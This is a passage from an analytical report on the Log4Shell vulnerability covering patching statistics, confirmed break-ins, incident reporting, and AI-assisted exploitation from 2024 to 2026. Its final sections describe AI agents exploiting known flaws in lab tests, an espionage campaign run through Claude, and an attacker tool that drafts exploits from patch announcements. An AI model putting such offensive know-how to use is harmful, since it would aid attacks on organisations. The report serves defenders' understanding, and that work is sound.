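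Israel's National Cyber Directorate concentrated on critical infrastructure. It observed about 3 million attempts to exploit the flaw. It told the Board that it had closed the vulnerability relatively quickly, and responded quickly to the attacks that succeeded, because it assigned dedicated resources to critical infrastructure organisations.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre relied more on preparation and advice. After serious flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server earlier in 2021, it had introduced a system for scoring vulnerabilities and deciding when the government needed to coordinate a response. It used this system for Log4j, gave responders a kit of technical guidance with separate advice for company boards, and held a live question-and-answer session.

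The Board's report gives no patching rates for Israel, the United Kingdom or the US agencies under the directive, so readers can't tell from it which approach worked best. Its account of the Israeli response is the directorate's own assessment.

### What the response cost

One unnamed US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from the Log4j flaws. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is more than 16 people working full time for a year. The Board does not say how many systems the department had or how it divided the hours between searching, upgrading and checking for break-ins, so the figure cannot be scaled up to the whole government.

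Organisations told the Board that the response often lasted weeks or months and delayed other essential work, including fixes for other vulnerabilities. Attackers could therefore have benefited from Log4Shell indirectly, by exploiting flaws that staff had put off fixing.

The Board also warned that the pressure had led to burnout and might drive people out of the profession. It cited British advice to company boards dated 17 December 2021, a week after disclosure. The concern was reasonable, especially as many staff worked through weekends and holidays, but the Board had no data on how many people left.

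### How much remained vulnerable

No organisation has counted the vulnerable copies of Log4j in use. The published figures measure different things, such as downloads, packages, organisations, servers or applications, so a fall from one kind of figure to another doesn't show progress.

The longest series is Sonatype's count of downloads from Maven Central. IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* and a summary by HEAL Security give the numbers for early 2022. Figures for later years are in Cloud Wars, SiliconANGLE (2024) and Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025). The newest are in Woollacott's *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (ITPro, 8 December 2026).

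Cloud Wars also reports a count of organisations by the security company Tenable. IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports a count of applications by Contrast Security, which monitors programs as they run. The package and project figures are the ones from Google and from Zhang and colleagues given in the previous section.

| Date | What was counted | Still vulnerable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
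| At disclosure, December 2021 | Downloads of log4j-core | More than 99% | Woollacott |
| 19 December 2021 | Affected packages on Maven Central | About 75% had no fixed version | Google |
| January 2022 | Downloads | Nearly half | IT Pro |
| 4 February to 10 March 2022 | Downloads | 41% | HEAL Security |
| March 2022 | Affected libraries on Maven Central | 65% | Zhang and colleagues |
| October 2022 | Affected libraries on Maven Central | 50% | Zhang and colleagues |
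| About a year after disclosure | Organisations | 72% | Cloud Wars |
| December 2021 to about a year later | All downloads in the period, more than 130 million | 34% | Cloud Wars |
| April 2023 | Popular Java projects on GitHub that used log4j-core | 40% | Zhang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | Servers | About 125,000, "potentially" | Singh and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | Java applications | 12% | IT Pro |
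| 2024 | Downloads | 13% | SiliconANGLE |
| 2025 | Downloads, 299.6 million in total | 13% | Sonatype |
| 2026 | Downloads of log4j-core | Nearly 12% over the year, 10.3% in the latest count | Woollacott |

Tenable's 72% is higher than the other percentages from 2022, probably because a single old copy is enough to make an organisation vulnerable. If every organisation had 127 copies of Log4j and a 99% chance of fixing each one, about 72% of organisations would still have at least one vulnerable copy. Tenable's figure is therefore compatible with a very thorough clean-up as well as a poor one.

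Singh and colleagues took the figure of 125,000 servers from a press report and describe the servers as only potentially vulnerable. The figure comes without a total number of servers, so it can't be converted to a percentage.

Downloads are the easiest to count, but they only loosely reflect the software in use. HEAL Security's summary lists automated build systems, poorly maintained projects, and testing by researchers and attackers as likely reasons for the vulnerable downloads of early 2022. Download counts also miss servers that were installed in 2020 and never updated.

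Press reports often overlook the difference between downloads and installations. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* presented Sonatype's figure of 13% of downloads as 13% of "active Log4j installations". DFRLab's *Driving Software Recalls* (2023) reported that as many as 30% of users were still on vulnerable versions in 2022, also based on download data.

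Sonatype has counted the same thing throughout, so its download figures do show a trend. The vulnerable share fell from nearly all downloads to about 40% within three months and to 13% by 2024, then hardly changed for a year. Woollacott reports that about 2.49 million of almost 24.3 million downloads, or roughly 10%, were vulnerable in the latest count, which would be the first clear improvement since 2024.

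ITPro's article is the only source for those latest numbers. It attributes them to Sonatype and links to the company's *The AI-Era Software Assembly Line*, but the August 2026 version of that report contains no Log4j figure. The most recent share in Sonatype's own publications is the 13% for 2025. The new numbers are still plausible, because the article refers to millions of vulnerable downloads a month, and 24.3 million is close to the 2025 monthly average of about 25 million.

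If 24.3 million is a monthly total, the number of vulnerable downloads has fallen by less than their share, which is down about 90%, because total downloads have more than doubled. Before disclosure, developers downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times in three or four months, or about 7 to 9.5 million times a month, and almost all of those copies were vulnerable. The current 2.49 million vulnerable downloads a month are still between a quarter and just over a third of that.

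The averages also hide large differences between countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* gives 29% for India, 28% for China and 22% for Japan, compared with 9% for the United States and 8% each for Brazil and France. These must be shares of each country's own Log4j downloads, because they add up to more than 100%.

In July 2022 the Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in systems for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer". After five years, the download figures are consistent with that forecast.

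### Why old copies persist

Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that about 95% of the vulnerable components that developers download already have a corrected version, so a lack of fixes is not the reason developers still download them. Apache even released corrected versions of Log4j for Java 6 and 7, so organisations with old Java systems had a fix to install.

Infosecurity Magazine summarises three explanations from Sonatype: developers choose a dependency once and never revisit it, they do not see the dependencies that other components bring in, and they choose libraries for their popularity rather than their security. The first two fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that nearly all projects on Maven name a single preferred version. A project with no active maintainer will therefore fetch the same vulnerable Log4j every time someone builds it.

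The third explanation applies less well to Log4j itself, since the vulnerable and corrected versions belong to the same popular library, but it may help explain why developers choose a popular component that still contains an old Log4j. In *The AI-Era Software Assembly Line*, Sonatype examined vulnerable dependencies in applications created since March 2024. For nearly two-thirds of the vulnerable dependencies from Maven Central, a version with materially lower risk was already available when the developer or AI assistant made the choice. So some old copies of Log4j remain from before 2021, and others may be entering new software.

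Sonatype sells tools that would help with all three problems. Its explanations also cover only people who build software, not those who buy it. A clinic may be running appointment software from a company that has closed, a medical device that only its manufacturer can update, or an old program that works and that nobody wants to risk breaking. The copies of Log4j in these systems may not appear in the download figures.

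Many organisations that upgraded Log4j appear to have stopped once they were free of Log4Shell. Synopsys, which sells code-analysis tools, looked at how often its customers' queries concerned each version, and found that 2.17.2 never reached the volume of 2.17.1. According to Apache's list of vulnerabilities, version 2.17.1 contains the flaw that Leinonen reported in 2025 and five of the six Log4j flaws with 2026 CVE numbers. None is nearly as serious as Log4Shell, but an organisation that has not upgraded since 2021 would have to jump many versions at once if a serious flaw appeared.

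IT Pro reports that 32% of applications still relied on version 1 of Log4j, which Apache no longer supports and will not patch if new flaws are found.

### How fast organisations patch now

Log4Shell received an unusual amount of attention. The best recent evidence on other flaws that attackers are using is the annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) from the telecoms company Verizon. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) examines flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, which includes Log4Shell. CyberScoop reports that the figures cover more than 13,000 organisations.

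The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of vulnerabilities and their repair. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) presents Qualys's own analysis of these records. An "instance" in them appears to mean one flaw on one system.

| Measure for flaws in the KEV catalogue | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% | Verizon |
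| Median time to a complete fix | 32 days | 43 days | Verizon |
| Instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% | Abbasi |
| Instances fixed before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% | Abbasi |
| Total instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million | Abbasi |

Every measure of speed got worse, even though organisations fixed more instances. By these figures, they fixed about 216 million by the 28th day in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025, an increase of nearly 60%, while the total number of instances rose by 78%. Verizon likewise found that the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch than the year before. Abbasi doesn't say how much of Qualys's increase came from new flaws and how much from scanning more systems.

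Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days. Verizon's median is 43 days, probably because it measures how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on all its computers. An organisation may repair most of them in the first week or two but take longer to reach the last one. For the same reason, most organisations could remain exposed to Log4Shell a year after disclosure even if they had repaired nearly every copy. By Qualys's count, 9% of instances in 2025, about 47 million, had no near-term prospect of repair.

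Sonatype found that between January 2024 and May 2026, the median age of unresolved vulnerabilities in its customers' applications fell by more than half. Of the problems customers resolved, they fixed more than half within a day. But the median age also falls when many new vulnerabilities are added, even if nobody fixes them any faster. Sonatype also found that the average application had more than four times as many serious vulnerabilities in June 2026 as four years earlier. In the earliest groups of serious vulnerabilities it tracked after March 2024, nearly half were still open after more than a year.

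Verizon suggested that the Qualys data might show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process can go while people must assess, schedule and approve each change. Abbasi concludes that organisations need automated repair, which Qualys sells. The conclusion still has some merit, because three years of more tools and pressure from mandates have not kept up with the volume. In December 2021, automation could have taken over much of the work of installing 2.15.0, 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1, but it would have done little for a clinic whose supplier had not yet released an update.

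## Damage and continuing attacks, 2022 to 2026

On 13 December 2021 Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, told industry leaders that Log4Shell was "one of the most serious I've seen in my entire career". Seven months later, the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that it knew of no significant attack through the flaw on critical infrastructure or other organisations. The Board was somewhat surprised that attackers had exploited Log4j less than many experts predicted.

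Three weeks of exploitation in December 2021 put Log4Shell on CISA's list of the vulnerabilities that attackers most routinely exploited that year. But the Board found little sign of the damage that people had feared. US intelligence agencies reviewed the question at the Board's request and said their own analysis did not contradict the Board's account of the exploitation or its effect on US interests.

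Several confirmed break-ins make the damage look more serious than that finding suggests. Some became public only after the Board had finished.

### Break-ins in the United States

Most of the confirmed US cases involved VMware Horizon, the remote desktop product that Sophos saw attackers targeting from 19 January 2022. VMware had released fixes in December. CISA and CGCYBER's *Malicious Cyber Actors Continue to Exploit Log4Shell in VMware Horizon Systems* (2022) describes two related break-ins at organisations that it does not name. (CGCYBER is the US Coast Guard's cyber command.)

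At the first organisation, attackers installed software that let them control a computer remotely and record what its users typed. The advisory mentions no stolen data.

The second organisation lost much more. Attackers entered by late January 2022, probably through an unpatched Horizon server. They reached a database of sensitive law enforcement data, a mail server and the organisation's disaster recovery network. They also obtained credentials for several accounts, including administrators' accounts.

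Over three weeks, one of the organisation's servers sent more than 130 gigabytes of data to an address abroad, which CISA and CGCYBER considered likely theft. Investigators also found archives of sensitive law enforcement investigation data under an account the attackers controlled. A second group of attackers was also in the network and exploited a different VMware flaw in April.

The agencies advised any organisation that had not promptly updated Horizon in December to assume that attackers had already broken in. On 28 July CISA (2022) announced that it had helped an organisation with an unpatched Horizon server in May and June. This may be a third victim, although the dates overlap with CISA's work at the second. The announcement describes five malware samples but no losses.

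A US federal agency was also a victim. According to CISA and FBI's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022), attackers sponsored by the Iranian government entered the agency's network through a Horizon server as early as February 2022. They stole credentials, gave themselves an administrator account for the whole network and installed software to mine cryptocurrency on the agency's computers. The advisory reports no theft of files.

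Emergency Directive 22-02 had required federal civilian agencies to deal with the Log4j flaws by the end of December, so this server should have been safe at least a month before the attack. CISA discovered the break-in only in April, when it searched older network records. Its investigators worked at the affected agency from mid-June to mid-July, and the public learned of the case on 16 November.

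There is less evidence about other products and about ransomware. The Cyber Safety Review Board cites a March 2022 report in which the security company Mandiant described significant intrusions by several groups attacking MobileIron, software organisations use to manage employees' phones. An unnamed security company told the Board that it had investigated multiple ransomware incidents involving Log4Shell from January to March 2022, and another had seen attackers use the flaw to deliver several kinds of ransomware. The Board does not identify the victims or say what they lost or paid.

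### Belgium's defence ministry and North Korean attacks

Belgium's defence ministry detected an intrusion on 16 December 2021, six days after Apache released the first fix. It disclosed the attack on 19 December, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *EU declarations, DDoS attacks, and the erosion of norms and rules*. CyberScoop's *Intruders leverage Log4j flaw to breach Belgian Defense Department* reported that officials said the attackers had exploited Log4j, and that parts of the ministry's network had been down since 16 December.

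Five days after the attack on the Belgian military, staff were still restoring internet-connected services. AFP's *Belgian military in five-day battle against cyberattack* (2021) quotes a military spokesman, Olivier Severin, who named no suspects and gave no details of the systems involved. The known loss is therefore several days of disrupted service, and it is unclear whether the attackers also took data.

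On 18 July 2022, Belgium's foreign minister said that Chinese hackers had targeted the defence and interior ministries. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese hackers target Belgian ministries* lists three groups in connection with the defence ministry and cites press reports that date those attacks to 2021. That date is consistent with the December intrusion, but the minister may have meant a different attack that year.

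In September 2022 Cisco Talos reported that Lazarus, a group backed by North Korea, had attacked energy providers between February and July by exploiting Log4Shell in Horizon servers. The targets included providers based in the United States, Canada and Japan. Talos thought the group wanted long-term access for spying, and it did not report any power cuts. In December 2023 Talos linked Lazarus to further Log4Shell attacks on manufacturing, agricultural and physical security companies.

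The Board's finding on critical infrastructure, which includes energy providers, was out of date within two months. Some other evidence was already available when the Board published its report. CISA and CGCYBER had issued their advisory 18 days earlier, and the Board was still taking evidence two weeks after the advisory. CISA, whose director had commissioned the review, had investigators at the federal agency on the day the report appeared.

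The Board may not have known about the federal agency, or it may have thought that neither case was significant. The second explanation would mean that an attack had to disrupt an essential service or affect many organisations at once to count as significant. People named in the stolen law enforcement files might still consider that theft significant.

### Why the known damage was limited

Even with these cases, the known damage is small for a flaw in so many systems. The emergency response certainly prevented some break-ins. At the two US victims where the date of entry is known, attackers got in during late January or February 2022, through servers that VMware's December fixes would have protected. Organisations that updated promptly avoided those attacks.

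It is harder to show that the response explains the low total. Botnets were using the flaw within about a day, before most organisations could have found their copies of Log4j. About a year later, Tenable still found vulnerable systems at 72% of organisations, though many of these may have fixed their internet-facing servers and left only copies that attackers could not easily reach. To measure the effect of the response, researchers would have to compare break-ins at organisations that patched early with break-ins at those that patched late, but many organisations never collected the necessary data on exploitation.

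Differences between applications probably protected some systems too. Attackers could not easily tell in advance whether a company's in-house program met all the conditions for the attack, and a probe might get a response without leading to a break-in.

Horizon and MobileIron were different because many organisations ran the same product, so attackers could take a method that worked against one customer and reuse it against others. This would explain why these products are so prominent among the confirmed cases.

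Investigators also tended to look for attacks on these products. CISA and the FBI say that CISA found the federal agency's break-in because the agency's network had exchanged traffic with an address already linked to attacks on Horizon. A break-in through an unusual in-house program might not have left such a clue. The concentration of cases in these products is therefore only moderate evidence that other applications were harder to attack.

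Attackers may also have lacked the people to exploit all the systems they had gained access to. Software can try the same attack on thousands of servers, but in 2022 it usually took skilled people to explore a network, find valuable data and prepare a ransom demand. Mining cryptocurrency needs less attention, which may be why it was common in the early attacks.

The first Log4j attacks were limited, but officials in early 2022 feared that attackers would lie in wait, Cybersecurity Dive reported. An attacker who installs a backdoor on a server before the owner patches Log4j can still use it afterward.

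If a shortage of people was the main limit on attackers, damage should have kept appearing as they worked through the systems they had entered. The later state-backed cases are consistent with this, but they are too few to establish a pattern, and some of those attackers entered months after the disclosure. Nobody has counted the systems that attackers entered and then ignored. Whether attackers were short of people matters for AI-assisted attacks because AI agents could do some of the work that attackers once needed people to do.

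The evidence is strongest for the last explanation, that much of the harm went unreported. Reporting was mostly voluntary. The public advisory about the break-in at the federal agency came nine months after the break-in and did not name the agency. The ransomware incidents are known only because a security company answered the Board's questions.

Underreporting cannot fully explain the lack of reported catastrophes, because some harm is difficult to hide. If attackers had used Log4Shell to shut down a regional power grid or dozens of hospitals, the public would have noticed, even if the cause took time to establish. Spying and theft, however, can remain secret for years, sometimes even from the victim. The Board was probably right that there had been no catastrophe by July 2022, but its finding is weak evidence of how many organisations attackers had quietly entered.

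### Four years of attempts at one telescope

The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability", meaning that it expected old copies of Log4j to remain in use, and attacks to continue, for years. The longest series of measurements of attempted attacks comes from the reactive network telescope in India run by Singh and colleagues.

Between 10 December 2021 and 31 October 2025, the network telescope's 209 IP addresses received 704,407 connections carrying Log4Shell attempts from 5,404 source addresses. The traffic came from many places at first, but from 2023 onward a few sources sent nearly all of it.

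| Period | Country that sent the most | Its share of the traffic | Number of its addresses | Concentration by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | United States | 23.9% | Not given | Top five networks sent about 59% |
| 2022 | United States | 33.1% | Not given | Top five sent about 63% |
| 2023 | Poland | 95.2% | 6 | One sent over 95% |
| 2024 | Bulgaria | 61.2% | 8 | One sent over 60% |
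| January to October 2025 | Germany | 98.7% | 24 | One sent over 97% |

Singh and colleagues give a figure of 404,329 connections next to Poland's share for 2023. This is probably the total for all countries that year, because it is larger than the 403,832 connections they report for Poland over the whole study. Poland's share would then be about 385,000 connections.

On that reading, six addresses sent about 55% of everything the telescope recorded in almost four years. They also made 2023 the busiest year; without them, its total would have been about 19,000.

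Yearly totals like these are a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one person with a few rented servers can produce a record year, and the total will fall sharply when that person stops. The number of different source addresses is a better sign of continuing interest, though one attacker can use many. That number rose fairly steadily throughout the study, so the activity was not confined to the few dominant machines.

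Singh and colleagues conclude that attackers moved from opportunistic mass scanning to more targeted probing. In their data, the traffic became more concentrated and scanners tried a wider range of the network ports that web applications use. But the Polish sources spread their connections fairly evenly across the telescope's addresses, which looks more like mass scanning by a few machines. The telescope also had no real systems that an attacker would have had reason to choose.

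About 93% of the attempts contained commands to run or instructions to download software. Most of the others only tested whether a system was vulnerable. In December 2021, by contrast, Akamai found that most of the activity it saw was reconnaissance or testing. The 93% figure suggests that most of the later traffic was meant to take over machines, although it may largely reflect the methods of the few sources that sent the most attempts.

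The telescope cannot show whether these attempts succeeded anywhere. The senders may still have been finding victims, or they may have left an automated tool running because it took almost no effort or money. Poland's share also does not show where the operators were.

Other telescopes might have recorded different sources. Singh and colleagues compared their 2022 data with those of Hiesgen and colleagues and found correlations of 0.59 with the US telescope and 0.63 with one of the European ones. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the counts rose and fell exactly in step.) The Indian telescope therefore recorded some of the same trends that year, but the comparison does not cover 2023 to 2025, when the extreme concentration appeared.

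Telescopes miss attackers who choose their targets, so attacks like those on the US federal agency and the energy providers might hardly appear in such data. The telescope's counts could therefore move in the opposite direction from the damage. The study confirms the Board's forecast that attempts would continue for years, but it cannot show how much harm they did.

### Counting victims since 2022

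In July 2022 no central record of Log4j break-ins existed, and the Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the reporting laws needed to create one were limited or not yet in force. Little has changed in the United States. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but organisations do not have to comply until CISA issues a detailed rule.

CISA's cyber incident reporting rule would require critical infrastructure organisations to report substantial incidents to the agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed Congress's deadline for the rule, and in July 2026 it expected to finish by September. It then sent the final version to the White House budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call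 for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. Meanwhile, CISA had expanded its existing incident form to collect more detail on attackers' methods, using a standard catalogue maintained by MITRE. The expanded form will make the reports CISA receives more useful, but it does not require anyone to submit a report.

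Once in force, the rule should give CISA a much better count of serious break-ins at critical infrastructure organisations. The count will still leave out break-ins that victims do not notice and those in other industries. The European Union's reporting duty, which began in September 2026, applies to product manufacturers, who may know that attackers are exploiting a product without knowing which customers they have broken into.

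In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated Log4Shell, along with those of all the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo in which the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, cited a "commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources". The Board had published three reports and was investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of break-ins at US telecoms companies that officials blamed on China.

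In February 2025 Troy Edgar, now the department's deputy secretary, told senators that the department planned to re-establish the Board "at the right time". More than four months after the dismissals, a group of senators complained that it had still not done so and called for the Board's immediate return, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

In September 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a bill by Senator Ed Markey that would create a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a separate bipartisan bill in Congress that would create a review board for cybersecurity and AI. That bill followed a series of technology outages in November.

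These proposals suggest that the department has not revived the original Board. If a new board also lacked the power to compel evidence, it would have similar trouble establishing how much damage an attack had done.

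## AI-assisted exploitation, 2024 to 2026

Attackers exploited Log4Shell within minutes of its disclosure without needing AI. But someone first had to develop the exploit, and attackers may have lacked the people to follow up on every server they entered. AI systems can now do part of the work of developing exploits and following up on compromised servers.

The evidence for AI-assisted exploitation varies in strength. In a laboratory test, researchers know what the AI system did, but nobody is defending the target. Investigators who obtain an attacker's files or account records can see how the attacker used AI against real victims. Often investigators have only a finished exploit or a rise in the number of attacks, and have to infer that AI played a part.

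### Laboratory tests

In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested whether AI agents could exploit 15 known flaws. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, and work through a task in many steps. Given the public description of each flaw, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, for about $8.80 per successful exploit. Without the descriptions it exploited only one, so it was much better at using a flaw described to it than at finding one. The other models tested exploited none.

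Larger tests followed in 2025. In CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best agent exploited at most 13%. Another group ran its system, CVE-Genie, on 841 recently published flaws and produced working exploits for 428 of them (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. These rates do not show which system was better, because CVE-Bench agents had to attack a running application from outside, while CVE-Genie set up its own copy of the vulnerable software and could use whatever had been published about the flaw.

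The best-known figure from 2026 is the 72.4% success rate at developing exploits that McKerchar's *The vulnerability flood is here* attributes to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The rate covers only flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, where 181 of 250 attempts succeeded. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, and Anthropic had left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage an exploit can do and that an attacker would also have had to get past. The comparison with Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, is more informative than the rate itself, because Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at the same task.

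A less formal test came closer to the conditions of December 2021. In late August 2026, the print-management software company PaperCut disclosed two serious flaws. Security researchers, including the company Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). If the Cyber Safety Review Board's hypothesis about BoundaryX is correct, people took about three days to develop a Log4Shell exploit from the public fix. The comparison is only suggestive, because one flaw may have been easier to exploit than the other.

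### Why figures for time to exploit conflict

If AI is speeding up attackers, the time to exploit should be falling. The most quoted figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a mean of 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, counted from the release of a patch rather than the flaw's disclosure. A negative mean indicates that, on average, exploitation began before the patch was released.

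Time to exploit depends on when the count starts. Log4Shell's nine minutes are counted from the publication of the exploit code, but the figure is negative if counted from Apache's release of the fix, because exploitation began before then.

The mean also combines zero-days with n-days. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws in a year. They start using two of them 60 and 10 days before the patch, and the other three 2, 5 and 28 days after it.

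| Calculation | Time to exploit |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five flaws | −7 days |
| Median of all five flaws | 2 days |
| Mean of the three n-days | About 12 days |
| Median of the three n-days | 5 days |

All four results are correct. The mean is negative only because attackers used one flaw for two months before anyone fixed it. The mean of the other four is about plus six days. An organisation deciding how quickly to install patches should look at the n-day figures, because fast patching cannot prevent an attack that happens before the patch exists.

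*From Zero-Day to Exploit in 10 Hours* cites *M-Trends 2026* for a median of ten hours between disclosure and the first working exploit. But Google's discussion of time to exploit and Mandiant's own summary in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) both give a mean of minus seven days, and neither mentions ten hours. A working exploit also doesn't necessarily mean an attack, since researchers write exploits too.

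The same article's claim that attackers exploit 28.3% of disclosed vulnerabilities within 24 hours cannot be right, because Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) puts exploitation at 0.8% of the more severe flaws disclosed in 2025. The 28.3% is probably the share of exploited vulnerabilities that were exploited within 24 hours.

The other figure, 44 days, is real but old. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) lists it as the value for 2020 in Mandiant's series, between 63 days in 2018–19 and 32 days in 2021–22. The value for 2023 was five days. (The article describes the series as medians, whereas Google calls its measure a mean.)

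On these numbers, the mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025. It had already fallen by 58 days by 2023, before the first experiments with AI agents, so most of the decline must have another cause. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

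Google Cloud counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year seen over the last five years, so a sudden surge in zero-days does not explain the recent negative values either. However, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the three flaws attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, in products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days. Several groups began exploiting the SAP and Microsoft flaws only after the patches came out. Time to exploit records only the first attack on each flaw, so it excludes these later attacks.

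The 22 seconds in Help Net Security's title is the median time in 2025 between one criminal group breaking into a network and handing the access to another group, which may then install ransomware. In 2022, the median was more than eight hours. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Criminals had therefore become much faster by changing how they worked together, which is another reason not to assume that AI is behind every increase in speed.

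Other organisations use different data and starting points. The Zero Day Clock project measures the time from public disclosure to the first detected attack. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the mean time was almost two months in 2024, 21.5 days in 2025 and minus eight hours on 23 July 2026. A negative mean does not show that most of the flaws were zero-days, although IT Brief infers this. In the example above, the mean is negative but only two of the five flaws are zero-days. However, the project separately reports a zero-day rate of more than 80%.

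The figure for 2026 may also be too low. If the project groups flaws by the year they were disclosed, its July figure includes June flaws that attackers exploited immediately but not June flaws that they will first exploit in 2027. The mean would then rise as the project added slower attacks.

Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Between 2024 and 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. The mean was more than five times the median in both years, which could be explained by a few flaws that attackers began exploiting very late. Because both measures fell, exploitation probably became faster, although CISA may also have become quicker at adding flaws to the catalogue.

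### From single cases to a trend

Investigators have direct evidence of AI in some attacks. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025) describes a campaign against about 30 organisations in technology, finance and other industries. According to Anthropic, hackers it believes were sponsored by the Chinese state used its Claude model to carry out reconnaissance, develop exploits and extract data, with little human involvement. Because Anthropic provides the model, it did not have to infer the use of AI from the attack alone.

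Google's evidence in 2026 was more mixed. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, April 2026) reported that Google's threat researchers had already seen attackers using language models to help develop exploits, and sellers on underground forums advertising AI tools for this.

In May Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it judged attackers had developed with AI. It had "high confidence" that they had used an AI model, though it had not observed this directly. The group had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, but Google worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw before the campaign began, so the case does not show how much damage such an exploit would do.

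Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. The evidence is clearer for discovery. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over the same eight months, Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities, or almost 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month.

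Google attributed the increase to attackers rapidly exploiting high-risk flaws rather than to a flood of new zero-days. Its researchers wrote only that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier or more efficient to use AI on patches and public announcements than to discover new zero-days. Another explanation is that attackers had more flaws to choose from. The number of exploited flaws rose by about two-thirds while disclosures doubled during the year, so attackers may not be exploiting a larger share than before.

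In one of Google's examples, an AI research agent from the company Hacktron AI, working without human help, found a flaw in BeyondTrust software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. AI's role in finding a flaw should be kept separate from its role in attacks, because it is unclear from the speed of these attacks whether the attackers also used AI.

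Google also found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to allow remote code execution (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). This may partly reflect researchers' choice of software to examine. The nine flaws that Apache found in log4net with AI tools, for example, affected only log records. But if AI does find more flaws like Log4Shell, defenders will have more patches to install, and more of them will be urgent.

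### A tool that works from patches

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave much stronger evidence that attackers were using AI on n-days. Researchers found an attacker's tool on a server left exposed to the internet. Riley reports that it connected to several language models, examined changes to popular web applications after each patch announcement, and drafted and ran exploits without a person approving each step. Google had written in the previous edition, two months earlier, that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets.

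The server also held data from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and had left a comment in Russian in the tool's settings. The same server contained password-guessing scripts, so some of the stolen data may have come from guessed passwords rather than exploits the tool had written. This is good evidence that attackers were running such a tool, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

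According to Google, the attackers are interested in patches because a patch gives a language model a limited amount of material to examine. A search for an unknown flaw has no such limit. GPT-4 had shown the same difference in the 2024 tests.

For Log4j, the limited material would have been the fix in its public code. In 2021 an attacker had to notice that change among all the others published by open source projects, and then understand it. A tool that examines every change to a set of popular programs could find and interpret the fix without being told in advance which change mattered. However, the tool Google found waited for patch announcements, so it might have missed a fix that Apache had not yet announced.

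Google also saw attackers using open source AI frameworks designed for penetration testing. One attacker used a framework during a break-in at a US aerospace organisation, and another scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia between late August and early October. According to Riley, these frameworks for now leave many traces when they run without restrictions, which makes them easier for defenders to detect.

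### The PaperCut campaign

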